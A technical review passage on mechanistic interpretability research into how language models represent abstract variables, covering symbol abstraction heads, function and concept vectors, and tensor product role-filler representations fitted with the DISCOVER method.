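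A variable should also be able to change its value. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this by giving models texts in which, for example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and their contents are then swapped. They then asked the models what Box R contains. They found that the models keep the original record and redirect the lookup when the question comes, rather than updating the record when they read about the swap. A question about Box R therefore leads to the place where the sock was first mentioned. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of these answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

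The network uses the new binding to find the answer, although it does not overwrite the stored value as a computer would. For a short list, this is enough to call the name a variable and the index its address. The comparison becomes less convincing as the list grows, because the network can return part of the value stored at a neighboring index, which a computer looking up an address never does.

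## Heads that turn tokens into abstract variables

In the last section's examples, the variable has a name that appears in the prompt, such as "Bob" or "Box R". The ABA patterns from the infant experiments lack such a name. Nothing in "wo fe wo" stands for the link between the first and third syllables, so a network that represents this link as a variable has to work it out from which tokens match. Yang and colleagues looked for variables of this kind in Llama-3.1 70B, using prompts like this one:

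```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right answer is "ks". The tokens are random and the examples share none of them, so the model can't rely on word associations or on an ordinary induction head. It still answered correctly 95% of the time after two complete examples.

### Three steps from prompt to answer

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task, one after another.

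Symbol abstraction heads come first, in the early layers, and act at the last item of each complete example. At the second "iac", the head's query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value vector at the first "iac" carries the token's position in its example, not the token itself, so the head outputs something like "same as the first item". It outputs the same variable, which Yang and colleagues call A, at the second "ptest". In an ABB example, the third item matches the second, and the head outputs B.

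They took the idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer that Awni Altabaa and colleagues had designed for learning relations. Its attention operation, called relational cross-attention, computes the attention weights as usual but uses them to mix a separate set of learned vectors:

ordinary attention: outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *W*ᵥ*x*ⱼ

relational cross-attention: outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* puts on position *j*, *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, and *s*ⱼ is a learned vector that does not depend on the token at *j*. Suppose *s*₁ is [1, 0], *s*₂ is [0, 1], and the third item puts a weight of 0.9 on the item it matches and 0.1 on the other. Any ABA example then gives [0.9, 0.1], and any ABB example gives [0.1, 0.9]. The tokens affect the result only by whether they match. An ordinary transformer has no separate *s*ⱼ vectors, but a head can do nearly the same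 thing if its value matrix passes on a token's position and discards its identity.

The second step happens in the middle layers, at the final position, where the model has to produce an answer. Symbolic induction heads attend from there to the last items of the earlier examples and collect the variable that the first step wrote, which is A in both examples. The model has now predicted that an A comes next, but not which token it will be.

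In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the variable A into a token. Their queries contain the variable, their keys at "ks" and "ixe" contain the variable that each token stands for, and their values contain the tokens. The query matches the key at "ks", so the heads raise the logit for "ks". This is indirection as the checklist defines it. It works only if the model has already bound "ks" to A, and Yang and colleagues assume that something like binding IDs does the binding.

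### Swapping the variable or the token

Yang and colleagues used two pairs of prompts to separate variables from tokens. The first pair consists of the ABA prompt above and the ABB prompt described earlier, which have the same answer. Each complete example also ends with the same token in both prompts, but that token is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. The second pair consists of the prompt above and another ABA prompt that ends with "ixe ks" instead of "ks ixe", so the variable stays the same and the answer changes.

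If a researcher patches a head's output from the partner into the original prompt, the two pairs therefore predict different results:

| What the head carries | Partner with the other rule | Partner with the last two tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The variable | ixe | ks |
| The token | ks | ixe |

Yang and colleagues patched the first pair at the ends of the complete examples to find symbol abstraction heads, and at the final position to find symbolic induction heads. They patched the second pair at the final position to find retrieval heads. The three searches found largely separate sets of heads, mostly in early, middle and late layers respectively. The heads' attention patterns also fit their proposed roles. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples, more sharply in the second example than in the first. Retrieval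 heads attended to the correct answer in the unfinished example.

Individual heads had modest effects. The highest mediation scores for symbol abstraction heads were about 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 1.6. That is usually too little to change the answer of a model that is right 95% of the time, so several heads must carry out the first step together. The ablations described earlier, which had similar results for all three kinds of head, are stronger evidence that the heads matter as a group.

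### Traces of the token

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' queries, keys and value vectors across prompts. In this table, the first number in each cell is the correlation with the pattern expected if the vectors encode the variable, and the second is the correlation with the pattern expected if they encode the token:

| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Value vectors | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
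| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | – | – | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The value vectors of symbol abstraction heads vary mostly with the variable, as expected from the comparison with the Abstractor, while those of retrieval heads vary mostly with the token. The keys of symbol abstraction heads need to contain the token for the match to work, and apparently they also contain its position in the example.

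The two missing cells required longer patterns. An ordinary induction head matches on the preceding token, so a symbolic one might match on the preceding variable. It might instead match on position within the example, and both possibilities give the same result in three-item patterns. With patterns such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys followed position (0.63 and 0.73) more than the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). This makes sense because the preceding variable doesn't determine the next one in AABA, where A is followed once by A and once by B. "Induction" is therefore a rather loose name for what these heads do, which is to look up what stood in the same position in earlier examples.

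Unlike a variable in a computer program, the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the token. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only approximate symbolic processing, but they argue that part of a vector can be invariant even if the whole vector varies. The decoder described earlier was right more than 98% of the time on entirely new tokens, which suggests that some subspace of each output represents the variable independently of the tokens.

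This reply is good but incomplete, because a decoder can find a subspace that the network ignores. The retrieval heads offer some evidence that the network uses this subspace, since their queries correlate 0.57 with the variable and only 0.06 with the token. The model seems to have dropped most of the token information by the time it looks up the answer. A more direct test would patch only the invariant subspace and check whether the answer changes.

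When the model got a prompt wrong, its symbol abstraction heads followed the variable nearly as well as when it got one right (0.47 against 0.52). The symbolic induction heads showed a larger drop, from 0.63 to 0.49. Many of the errors may therefore arise after the first step, when the model combines the examples.

The task limits what these results can establish. It has two rules and two variables, and A is always the first item of an example, so a code for the variable A is also a code for that position, much like the ordinal indices that mark the second pair in a list. This code still counts as a variable by the criteria used here, though a modest one.

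### Other models

Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on 12 more open models, this time with ten examples in each prompt. The nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each got nearly every answer right and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

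Yang and colleagues suggest that these mechanisms may appear only above a certain model or training set size. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Li and Webb trained a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on the task from scratch and found symbol abstraction heads in it, though not the other two kinds.

The GPT-2 models had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, but almost no heads for the first step, symbol abstraction. If symbolic induction heads work on variables that symbol abstraction heads supply, it is unclear what the ones in GPT-2 were working on. The symbolic induction test may be too easy to pass, since any head whose output at the final position depends on the rule can pass it, including one that carries something as simple as "repeat the last item". The full three-step account therefore needs evidence for all the steps in the same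 model, as there is for Llama-3.1 70B.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report independent evidence for abstract rule codes in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They wrote sequences with the same pattern in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" for ABBA. They trained probes on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on the other. The probes transferred best in the middle layers. In about the same layers, it was harder to identify the word the model had just seen. The result held in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families.

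Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads and whole layers, and found that removing those in the middle did the most damage. But they chose the heads by how their activity varied together on arithmetic word problems, not by whether they carried the ABBA code. They note that such results show that the middle layers matter, but not which algorithm those layers carry out. Their work therefore supports the claim that models form token-independent rule codes about halfway up, but provides little evidence about the three kinds of head.

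### Letter strings and word pairs

To find out whether the same mechanism handles other tasks, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B letter strings and verbal analogies. In the letter strings, the last letter moved forward in the alphabet (i j k becomes i j l) or the first letter moved back (j k l becomes i k l). With two examples, the model completed 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In the verbal analogies, the words were either synonyms or antonyms:

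| Relation | First example | Second example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | impoverished : poor | courageous : brave | lazy | idle |
| Antonym | rich : poor | fearful : brave | energetic | idle |

As before, the two prompts lead to the same answer by different rules. The model ranked the correct word above the one the other relation would give in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems. Guessing would score 50%.

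In both tasks, patching again found heads for each step in early, middle and late layers. The letter strings needed a further step, because the answer z is not in the question "w x y". MLPs had their main effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first fetches y and then converts it into z. Fetching could work for any token, but converting works only if the model has learned what comes after y. This may partly explain why language models have had trouble with scrambled alphabets.

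The same layout doesn't have to involve the same heads. Yang and colleagues scored every head on each of a task's two relations and calculated how well the scores agreed:

| Correlation between the two relations | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Letter strings | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Verbal analogies | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

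For verbal analogies, the symbolic induction heads for synonyms are mostly different from those for antonyms. Correlations between tasks were also fairly low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.20 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.34 to 0.42 for symbolic induction heads. The retrieval heads for verbal analogies had almost no overlap with those for the other two tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a strategy and that some heads specialise in particular relations.

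The correlation of −0.63 may mean that the heads directly favour particular answers, which would be worse for the claim that they carry an abstract variable than specialisation would be. In the example above, patching in either direction should replace "idle" with its opposite, "active". If a head carries the relation and later layers apply it to the word in the question, patching the head should help in both directions. If the head instead directly favours "active" more in one prompt than in the other, patching it will help in one direction and hurt by the same amount in the other, which produces a negative correlation. ABA and ABB have the same design, with "ixe" replacing "ks" in both directions, but their correlation is 0.54. So the evidence that these heads carry an abstract variable is much better for ABA and ABB than for synonyms and antonyms.

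The names of the three kinds of head can also make the tasks look more alike than they are. Yang and colleagues define each kind by where they patch and which answer they expect, so any task a model solves from examples will probably have some heads that qualify. An early-to-late order is also almost guaranteed, because information about the rule has to be at the examples before it can reach the final position.

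### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads resemble the function vector heads that matter for few-shot learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model has to work out that the task is to find antonyms. Eric Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed how to extract a single vector that stands for such a task:

1. Run the model on many prompts for the task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
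2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer illustrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Choose the heads with the largest rises, averaged over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for this task.

The sum is the function vector. For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used ten heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a different prompt, about a third of the way up the layers. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, for questions that the model could answer when it had ten proper examples:

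| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 55.2% of the time.

Two results suggest that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers above it, rather than simply making likely answers more probable, for example by favouring all plural nouns. Some function vectors do point towards likely answers. But when Todd and colleagues replaced the antonym vector with one that matched it only on the 100 words it most strongly favoured, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Function vectors also had little effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues compare a function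 vector to a program's reference to one of its own functions.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined, as functions in a program can. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the vector for "give the capital of the first country", and subtracted the vector for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector worked 6% of the time, compared with 45% for ten examples.

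Yang and colleagues scored the heads of Llama-3.1 70B in this way on ABA and ABB prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.86 with those for symbolic induction. They conclude that these are essentially the same heads. Ordinary induction scores correlated at only 0.11 with symbolic induction scores, so the heads that repeat literal text are mostly different ones. Yin and Steinhardt's training results suggest that function vector heads may still develop out of heads that repeat literal text.

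The 0.86 correlation is partly expected, because both scores measure how patching at the final position affects the answers to the same problems. When Yang and colleagues instead calculated function vector scores at the last item of each example, the correlation was 0.47 with symbol abstraction heads and 0.06 with symbolic induction heads. This fits the proposed division of labour, in which the model works out the rule for each example and then combines the results.

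### The same task in a different format

If symbolic induction heads produce function vectors, we need to know how abstract function vectors are. New tokens are only one kind of change. A code for "antonym" should also stay the same when the examples are in French or the question is multiple choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this requirement as

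*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the network's code for a prompt *x* and *t* is any change that preserves the concept. They found that function vectors in Llama 3.1 failed it. Antonym prompts in English and French had similar vectors, but multiple-choice prompts formed a cluster of their own, with antonyms and categories mixed together.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extended the test to seven concepts and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The vectors still clustered by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the need to produce a letter doesn't by itself explain the difference.

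They also searched for heads whose outputs did stay similar across formats, using similarity analysis instead of patching, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In none of the four models did the five best heads for concept vectors include any of the five best for function vectors. It is no surprise that concept vectors vary less with format, since that is how Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads. A steering experiment is a better test. They mixed antonym examples with examples of translation into French, then asked about "salty". Llama 3.1 70B on its own leaned towards the French word for "salty" and gave "sweet" only 2%. This table shows which token gained the most probability when they added an antonym vector from each format:

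| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | sweet (+56 points) | sweet (+49) |
| French questions | su, as in "sucré" (+31) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The function vector carried over the format of the examples it came from, including the bracket before a multiple-choice answer, while the concept vector carried over mainly the relation. In a prompt with Spanish antonyms, a concept vector from English examples made the model more likely to produce the Spanish antonym, so the language came from the surrounding text.

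Concept vectors also have limits. The 2025 paper reports no stable code for "next" and "previous" across tasks such as naming the day after Monday and finding the letter that comes after a star in a row of symbols. Yang and colleagues found heads that distinguish successors from predecessors, but all their problems used the alphabet. The two results are compatible, since the heads may represent order only among letters.

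Models don't seem to rely much on concept vectors. Adding one to a prompt without examples had almost no effect. When Opiełka and colleagues patched heads from one format into another, they again found function vector heads and no concept vector heads. They suggest that concept vectors might recognise a relation that function vectors then carry out, or might be part of a backup circuit.

Two research groups disagree about which vectors are symbol-like. Opiełka and colleagues apply Yang and colleagues' two criteria, invariance and indirection, and conclude that concept vectors meet both while function vectors store content directly. Yang and colleagues consider the output of symbolic induction heads to be both symbolic and a function vector. Much of the disagreement is about which changes should leave a symbol the same, since a function vector can be the same for all tokens and still depend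 on the format. By the checklist used here, concept vectors are more invariant, but function vectors have a stronger effect on behaviour.

Yang and colleagues wrote all their ABA and ABB prompts with the same carets and line breaks. They have good evidence that the model represents A the same way whether the token is "ks" or "iac", but nobody has yet checked whether that representation stays the same when the pattern appears in an ordinary sentence or a multiple-choice question.

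## Role and filler representations

Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs can rely on addition because each name and each city has its own vector. When one vector has to hold a whole sentence, addition loses the word order. Adding role tags doesn't help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same sum as dogs + subject + cats + object. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each word by its role before adding, which produces a tensor product representation. He offered it as a way to design networks that handle symbols, and McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, now argue that ordinary networks learn it through training.

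### Multiplying a word by its role

A filler is an item, such as "dogs", and a role is the position it occupies, such as subject. Each has a vector. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number in *f* times the *j*-th number in *r*. Suppose cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1):

```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object     cats chase dogs
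    1  0               0  3               1  3
    2  0       +       0  1       =       2  1

dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object     dogs chase cats
    3  0               0  1               3  1
    1  0       +       0  2       =       1  2
```

The example leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The two sentences now have different matrices. To recover the subject, we multiply the matrix by the subject's role vector, (1, 0), a step called unbinding. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats", the result is (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

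Unbinding is this simple only because the role vectors are at right angles and have length one. If the object's vector were (1, 1), "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying by (1, 0) would give (4, 3), the sum of the vectors for "cats" and "dogs". Multiplying by (1, −1) would still recover (1, 2), the vector for "cats". Every role has an unbinding vector like this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

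A network's vectors have a fixed length and no obvious rows or columns, so McCoy and colleagues add a final step:

*h* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

The matrix *W* flattens the sum of products into a vector of the right length and may also stretch and rotate it, while *b* shifts the result. The numbers in *h* look meaningless to a person, but a network can undo these steps with another matrix.

For a fixed role *r*, *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*) equals *A*ᵣ*f*, where the matrix *A*ᵣ depends on the role but not on the filler. An attention head that always attends to the subject could bind it to its role by applying its own matrices, and a later head could unbind it in the same way. The central claim is that one matrix works for every word in a given role.

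### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues test this claim with a method called DISCOVER, which some of them had introduced in 2019 for recurrent networks:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the vectors of interest.
2. Label each input with its fillers and roles, according to some hypothesis about what the roles are.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
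4. On new inputs, replace the network's vectors with the formula's, let the network carry on, and count how often its whole output is right.

A probe needs to find only one property in a vector. The formula has to rebuild the vector well enough for the network to work with the copy. It also needs the right roles, and for a list of letters there are several candidates:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
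|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-way | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy lists of up to six letters, to reverse them, or to take letters alternately from the two ends. They used a multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer whose output half can read only the vector at the first letter. They added the bottleneck transformer because an ordinary transformer can store one letter at each position, so it never has to pack several into one vector.

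The two-way scheme fitted all 12 combinations of design and task. Its lowest average accuracy over ten networks was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists, and the other 11 averages were all above 0.99. Left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better, and right-to-left roles fitted the reversing ones better. The bag-of-words scheme failed on all three tasks, but it did reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order makes no difference.

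These failures matter because a formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything. The neighbour scheme, with 729 roles, did worse than the two-way scheme, with only 21, on every task that depends on order. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles but often had very different scores.

### What a full stop contains

A large language model has a vector for every token in every layer, and no single one obviously represents the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first position that can draw on every word. They examined five layers in each of seven models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B.

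A separate transformer was trained to write out the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, to check that this vector holds the sentence. It was always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly, and more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar. This decoder was then given the formula's vectors instead of the real ones.

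With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder still got every simple sentence right. For lists, the two-way scheme did about as well as the real vectors with only 12 roles, while a scheme that used the preceding word as the role did much worse despite having 301. The two-way scheme also did well on the longer sentences, where the decoder read the formula's vectors more accurately than the real ones. Roles based on grammar did substantially worse on those sentences, so the full stop's vector seems to store mainly word order.

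The formula can allow accurate decoding without describing everything in the vector. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to the vectors at full stops after simple sentences. It captured over 60% of the variation in those vectors for each of three language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, and over 90% for each of three embedding models, which produce a single vector for a whole text. Language models therefore store a good deal at a full stop besides these role and filler pairs.

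McCoy and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the decoder experiment. Only the new decoder used the formula's vectors, so the result doesn't show that the language model uses this structure.

### Replacing the whole input of GPT-OSS

Their next experiment therefore let a language model read the formula's vectors itself. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six kinds of problem:

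- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 * 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- putting past-tense sentences into the present
- turning statements into questions

They replaced the vector at every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. They left the instructions and worked examples alone because these were the same for every problem.

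Under the best role scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones. Each role specifies both where the stored word belongs and where it is stored. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, the vector at "spy" includes "tall" in the role "adjective of the subject, stored at the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, which ranged from 76% on syllogisms to over 96% on four of the others. Schemes that stored only one pair per token, or that used two-way positions, did worse.

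The number of roles is unlikely to be the main reason this scheme outperformed the two-way one. It had more roles in five of the six tasks, which could have helped, but in the sixth, syllogisms, it did better with fewer (1,772 versus 1,956). On the Python programs, even a simpler version with one pair per token and 99 roles slightly outperformed the two-way scheme, which had 1,329.

However, the roles contain a fair amount of analysis. In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether the digit is negative and which operators came before it. The formula also replaces only the model's representation of the problem, and DISCOVER doesn't explain how GPT-OSS computes the answer from it.

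### Editing one part of a structure

Because the formula is a sum, it predicts exactly how to change one part of a vector. In the example above, subtracting cats ⊗ subject from "cats chase dogs" and adding dogs ⊗ subject gives a matrix with the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), which is "dogs chase dogs". McCoy and colleagues used the fitted formula to make edits like this to a network's real vectors. The edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks, and at full stops the decoder was nearly as accurate on edited vectors as on unedited ones.

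In GPT-OSS, an edit has to change the vectors at every token that holds a trace of the edited item. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. These are some of them:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an expression | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
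| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

An input for the adjective edit might be "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The edit removes "polite" as the object's adjective and adds it as the subject's. GPT-OSS, when prompted for the present tense, should then respond as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

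Makelov, Lange and Nanda objected that a learned patching direction can change a network's answer by activating a dormant path, which the network doesn't normally use. These edits are much less likely to do so, because DISCOVER fits its vectors to the network's normal states and never trains them to change an answer.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the word's own token. This was nearly enough to replace a word, but it was substantially less successful for moving one. The identity of a word seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow.

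An edit that moves an adjective might just change its position in the word order. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences like these, moving "popular" to just before "librarian" in both:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth word to eighth, but in one it moves from a phrase about the dancer to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase about the tutor. If the edits changed only word order, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. Across eight such comparisons, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. When the sentences contained prepositional phrases, as these do, exchanged edits worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", exchanged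 edits worked much more often in some comparisons, up to 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS's encoding follows sentence structure, but for relative clauses it may be partly based on word order.

### Pairs that the formula has never met

A network could pass all these tests without combining roles and fillers. It might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and add the relevant ones together. It would need a separate vector for every word in every role, but the edits would still work because a researcher could subtract one vector and add another.

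The same is true of analogies between vectors. Zhang and McCoy found that small networks trained on sequences of numbers obey equations such as

(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) = (2 5 7)

where each bracket stands for the network's vector for that sequence. Among all the sequences tested, the one that the equation predicts was the closest match 99.2% of the time. The tensor product formula explains this, since everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. But the same terms cancel if "1 in second place" has a vector unrelated to any other. (Zhang and McCoy also built linear probes directly from the formula, as unbinding is a linear operation, and these did about as well as trained ones.)

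To tell the two possibilities apart, McCoy and colleagues left out some pairs of letter and position when they fitted the formula. For example, the data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The formula can still predict the missing vector if the network uses one matrix for everything in third place, but not if each pair has an unrelated vector.

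The formula might still get some answers right by elimination. Suppose a network copies the list A M C D Q W, and the formula has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. It can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, so guessing works one time in six. For *n* withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!:

| Withheld pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
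| Baseline | 100% | 50% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

With one withheld pair the test can't reveal anything, since elimination always gives the right answer. It becomes demanding only when several are missing.

McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two networks whose codes they had chosen. One used tensor products, and the other gave every role-filler pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when it had seen all the pairs. When some pairs were withheld, it still did well on the tensor-product network but failed completely on the random-vector one. The high accuracies reported earlier therefore could not have shown which kind of code a network used.

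Most of the trained networks passed. In the small ones, accuracy was well above the baseline when several pairs were missing, except for ordinary transformers on the interleaving task. Some of the other results varied a lot from run to run. All seven language models passed in their middle layers, but in the first layer some were at or below the baseline. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks but did not clearly pass on arithmetic. In preliminary tests with two withheld pairs, the formula reached 43% on arithmetic, below the 50% baseline, compared with 94% on syllogisms and 100% on the other four tasks.

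Many of these results depend on a change to the way DISCOVER fits the formula. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can itself learn an unrelated vector for every pair, and then it has nothing to go on when a pair is missing. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

loss = error + λ(‖*F*‖₂,₁ + ‖*R*‖₂,₁)

*F* contains all the filler vectors, *R* contains all the role vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each ‖·‖₂,₁ term adds up how much the vectors use each dimension, so the penalty favors solutions that leave many dimensions unused. In preliminary tests at full stops in three models, the penalty raised accuracy with five pairs withheld from 0% to between 86% and 90%.

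The penalty probably did not create this success by itself, because McCoy and colleagues chose its strength using withheld pairs that were not in the final test, and the network with random vectors failed under the same procedure. The better explanation is that the structure was in the networks and the unpenalised formula failed to capture it.

The networks themselves were trained on all these combinations, so the test measures how they encode familiar pairs. A network with a compositional code may still fail on new combinations.

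### What a good fit leaves open

In these experiments, the researchers supply the roles, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. Two-way positions include the left-to-right position, so a formula with two-way roles can fit a network that only counts from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they want to know whether networks use some tensor product code, not exactly which one. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned the roles itself, but only for recurrent networks on a small artificial language task.

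The formula also describes only the finished vectors, not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a transformer calculates a tensor product. DISCOVER doesn't trace how later layers use the structure, so it provides little evidence of indirection, the third item on the checklist. It provides stronger evidence for the other three items, because a role's vector is the same whatever fills the role, the product binds the role to its filler, and editing that product usually changes the output as expected.

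Several other ways of encoding structure fit the formula equally well. McCoy and colleagues note that all the main vector symbolic architectures, a family of such encodings, are special cases of the formula with suitable choices of *f*, *r* and *W*. When a vector holds only one pair, even simple addition is a special case. If we append a 1 to the filler vector and another to the role vector, their product contains every number in *f* and every number in *r*, and *W* can pick these out and add them. So a good fit to single-pair vectors can't distinguish multiplication from Feng and Steinhardt's additive tags. The evidence for multiplication comes from vectors that hold several pairs, where adding tags would lose the information about which filler goes with which role.

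### A transformer compiled from rules

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, approach the subject from the other direction. They write a symbolic program and translate it into the weights of a transformer, so they know what every number in the network does. The program completes patterns such as this one, where Q marks a question and A an answer:

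```
Q M V R S A R S V M . Q T U W V X Y A
```

In the example, the pieces on either side of V swap places, so the correct continuation is X Y V T U W. An induction head could continue a piece once it has started, because Y follows X in the question. Choosing the next piece is harder, because the network has to match T U W with M by role rather than by token.

The program is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. For example, a rule might copy a value from an earlier token to a later one if both have the same role. Each rule becomes one layer, whose queries and keys check the condition and whose value vectors carry out the action. The residual stream is divided into registers, one for each variable, and the value in a register is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This is a tensor product representation with very simple role and filler vectors.

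Both steps are exact. The match between a query *q* and a key *k* is

score = (*q* · *k*) / ‖*q*‖²

where *q* · *k* counts the variables on which they agree and ‖*q*‖² counts the variables that the query specifies. If a query specifies two variables and a key matches only one, the score is ½ and the layer ignores that position. Ordinary attention would usually give it some weight. The layer then adds twice the new value to the register and keeps only the largest entry. If (1, 0) stands for 3 and (0, 1) for 7, changing 3 to 7 gives (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2), which becomes (0, 1). This is true assignment. Oh and Demberg's language models, by contrast, kept the old record and redirected the lookup.

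Smolensky and colleagues also trained three ordinary transformers on the task from scratch:

| Test | Trained transformers | Compiled transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns like those in training | 86–100% | 100% |
| New symbols in the pieces | 0.5–0.7% | 100% |
| Pieces of seven symbols | 63–71% | 100% |
| Seven pieces | 18–33% | 100% |

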